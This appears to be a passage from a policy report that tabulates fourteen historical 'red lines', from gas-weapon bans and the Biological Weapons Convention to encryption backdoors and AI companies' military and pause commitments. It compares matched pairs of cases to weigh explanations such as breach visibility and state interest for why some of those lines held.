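| No gas shells, 1899 | Law | Stalemate in the First World War | Yes | At first, to the letter only | No | Low value |
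| No use of gas, 1925 | Law | Second World War | Yes | Yes, on Europe's battlefields | Yes, there | Visible breach |
| No fission papers, 1940 | Joint pledge | Fear of a German bomb | Until the state took over | Almost perfectly | Yes, mostly for other reasons | State interest |
| No hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Secret advice | Soviet bomb, Korean War | Never adopted | No | No | State interest |
| Göttingen pledge, 1957 | Joint pledge | Soviet threat | Yes | Yes, but nobody asked them | Yes, mostly for other reasons | State interest |
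| DNA pause, 1974 | Moratorium | Competition between laboratories | Yes, until it ended | Yes, as far as known | Yes, but the risk was probably small | Visible breach |
| No biological weapons, United States | Law | Soviet programme | Yes | Mostly | No large attack known | Independence from rivals |
| No biological weapons, Soviet Union | Law | Suspicion of America | Yes | No | No large attack known | Visible breach |
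| No wiretapping in internet standards | Standards policy | Police and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Partly | Visible breach |
| No backdoors, RSA Security | Company policy | Reported NSA payment | Yes | No, though RSA denies knowing | No | Visible breach |
| No backdoors, Apple in Britain | Technical design | Secret government order | Yes | Yes, as far as known | Partly | Other customers |
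| No AI for weapons, Google | Company policy | Military contracts, rivalry with China | No | Apparently, until 2025 | No | Costly exit |
| Two military limits, Anthropic | Contract | Pentagon blacklisting | Yes | Yes, as far as known | Unknown | Other customers |
| Promise to pause, Anthropic | Company policy | Careless competitors | No | Not clearly tested | Too early to tell | Independence from rivals |

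Only Google and Anthropic withdrew a promise, and each promise was a policy that the company could rewrite alone. The Soviet government secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention while the treaty's text stayed the same. A party has little need to cheat if it can easily change its promise, but if leaving would hurt it, it has a reason to stay and cheat. Unchanged wording is therefore poor evidence that a red line held.

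The visibility of a breach best explains five of the fourteen cases, more than any other factor. State interest is next and best explains three. Breit's scheme worked when the government wanted secrecy, and the advice against the hydrogen bomb failed when the president wanted the weapon. Apple and Anthropic are the main counterexamples to the state-interest explanation. Both defied a government and had plenty of revenue from other customers. Apple withdrew a feature as a result, and Anthropic lost military work.

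The explanation that some red lines survived because the weapons had little value is hard to test fairly, because anyone can decide afterwards that an unused weapon wasn't much use. Testing this explanation requires evidence from the time, such as American officers' doubts about biological weapons before Nixon renounced them.

Making a red line independent of what rivals do protects it less than the American renunciation suggests. Most of Oppenheimer's committee wanted to forgo the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviets did, but their proposal still failed. Many governments had accepted the Geneva Protocol only on condition that their enemies kept to it, yet it held in Europe. An unconditional line may last longer once a government has adopted it, but it is also harder to adopt.

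### Four matched pairs

Comparing two similar cases can rule out some of these explanations, and Anthropic's decisions to drop its promise to pause and keep its military limits are unusually similar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth made his demand in person on 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped the promise. The company had the same leaders and finances for both decisions. If immediate cost had decided the outcome, Anthropic would have kept the promise, which was costing it nothing that week, and dropped the military limits, which put billions of dollars of revenue at risk.

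The explanation that red lines survive when they work regardless of what rivals do fits better. Anthropic can avoid taking part in mass surveillance even if OpenAI takes part, but it can't prevent a catastrophe by pausing if a careless competitor carries on. However, a pause would have stopped much of Anthropic's business, whereas the military limits affected mainly one customer. Anthropic could also rewrite its promise to pause on its own, which fits the explanation that red lines survive when they are hard to abandon. The two decisions may have been linked, since a company that had just weakened one promise had an extra reason to be seen keeping another.

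The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, so its terms can't explain why the United States mostly complied and the Soviet Union didn't. The weapons' low value is also a weak explanation, because Nixon's argument that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary applied equally to the Soviet Union. Legro's emphasis on organisations helps explain the difference, since Soviet biologists and officers had their own reasons to want the programme. Secrecy was also easier in the Soviet Union. American officials would have had to hide a programme of 30,000 people from Congress and the press, while Soviet officials had to hide theirs mainly from foreigners. The United States had also ended its programme before it signed the treaty.

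Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018, but signed a classified agreement with the same customer in 2026 despite another protest. It had ample advertising revenue both times, so having other customers isn't enough to make a company refuse. Almost everything else had changed, including the size of the protest and the government's willingness to punish a supplier, and Google had withdrawn its published pledge. These two cases aren't enough to determine which change mattered most.

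RSA Security and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) both opposed government access to encryption in the 1990s, and both later received proposals from the NSA. Under a private contract, RSA made the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG its default. Around 2008, an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to the IETF called Extended Random. Researchers found in 2014 that it would have made a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG easier to exploit. The IETF never adopted Extended Random as a standard, but RSA built it into a product.

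This supports the explanation that red lines survive when breaches are visible, because the IETF debates its proposals in public and RSA negotiated its contract in private. But the IETF also had no product to sell, and its volunteers worked for many different employers, so the NSA couldn't win it over with one payment. There is also no evidence that the IETF's members recognised the hidden purpose of Extended Random, which may have failed for lack of interest. Openness didn't protect NIST, which relied on the NSA's expertise and approved Dual_EC_DRBG even after publishing drafts for comment.

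### How far the evidence goes

This report's sample over-represents famous cases. Historians write about Ypres and reporters write about Anthropic because something dramatic happened, while a firm that quietly turns down a contract or drops an unpublished rule leaves little trace. This makes it hard to say whether the sample overstates or understates how often red lines survive.

There are also few independent tests. One statistical study credited a norm with the decline of gas warfare. A reply, *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, pointed out that the study's 222 supposed cases of gas use were pairs of countries at war, and that only 29 of these pairs had a confirmed violation. Six of the 29 involved other banned weapons, and the remaining 23 came from just four wars.

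A line that nobody has tested easily earns a “yes” for conduct, as the Göttingen pledge did in the table.

Several explanations also often apply to the same case. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, they had little military value, the government wanted to be rid of them, and the decision didn't depend on the Soviets, so the case supports three explanations but can't show which of them mattered. Six explanations, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and fourteen cases can cover at most fourteen of those. Several of the cases also share a company, a treaty or an adversary, so they aren't all independent evidence.

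Secret breaches take years to come out. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat about fifteen years after it began. The Snowden documents came out seven years after NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG. The CIA had part-owned Crypto AG since 1970, but the full story emerged only in 2020. Anthropic's military limits and the contract terms that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon have been tested for less than a year, and much of the work they govern is classified.
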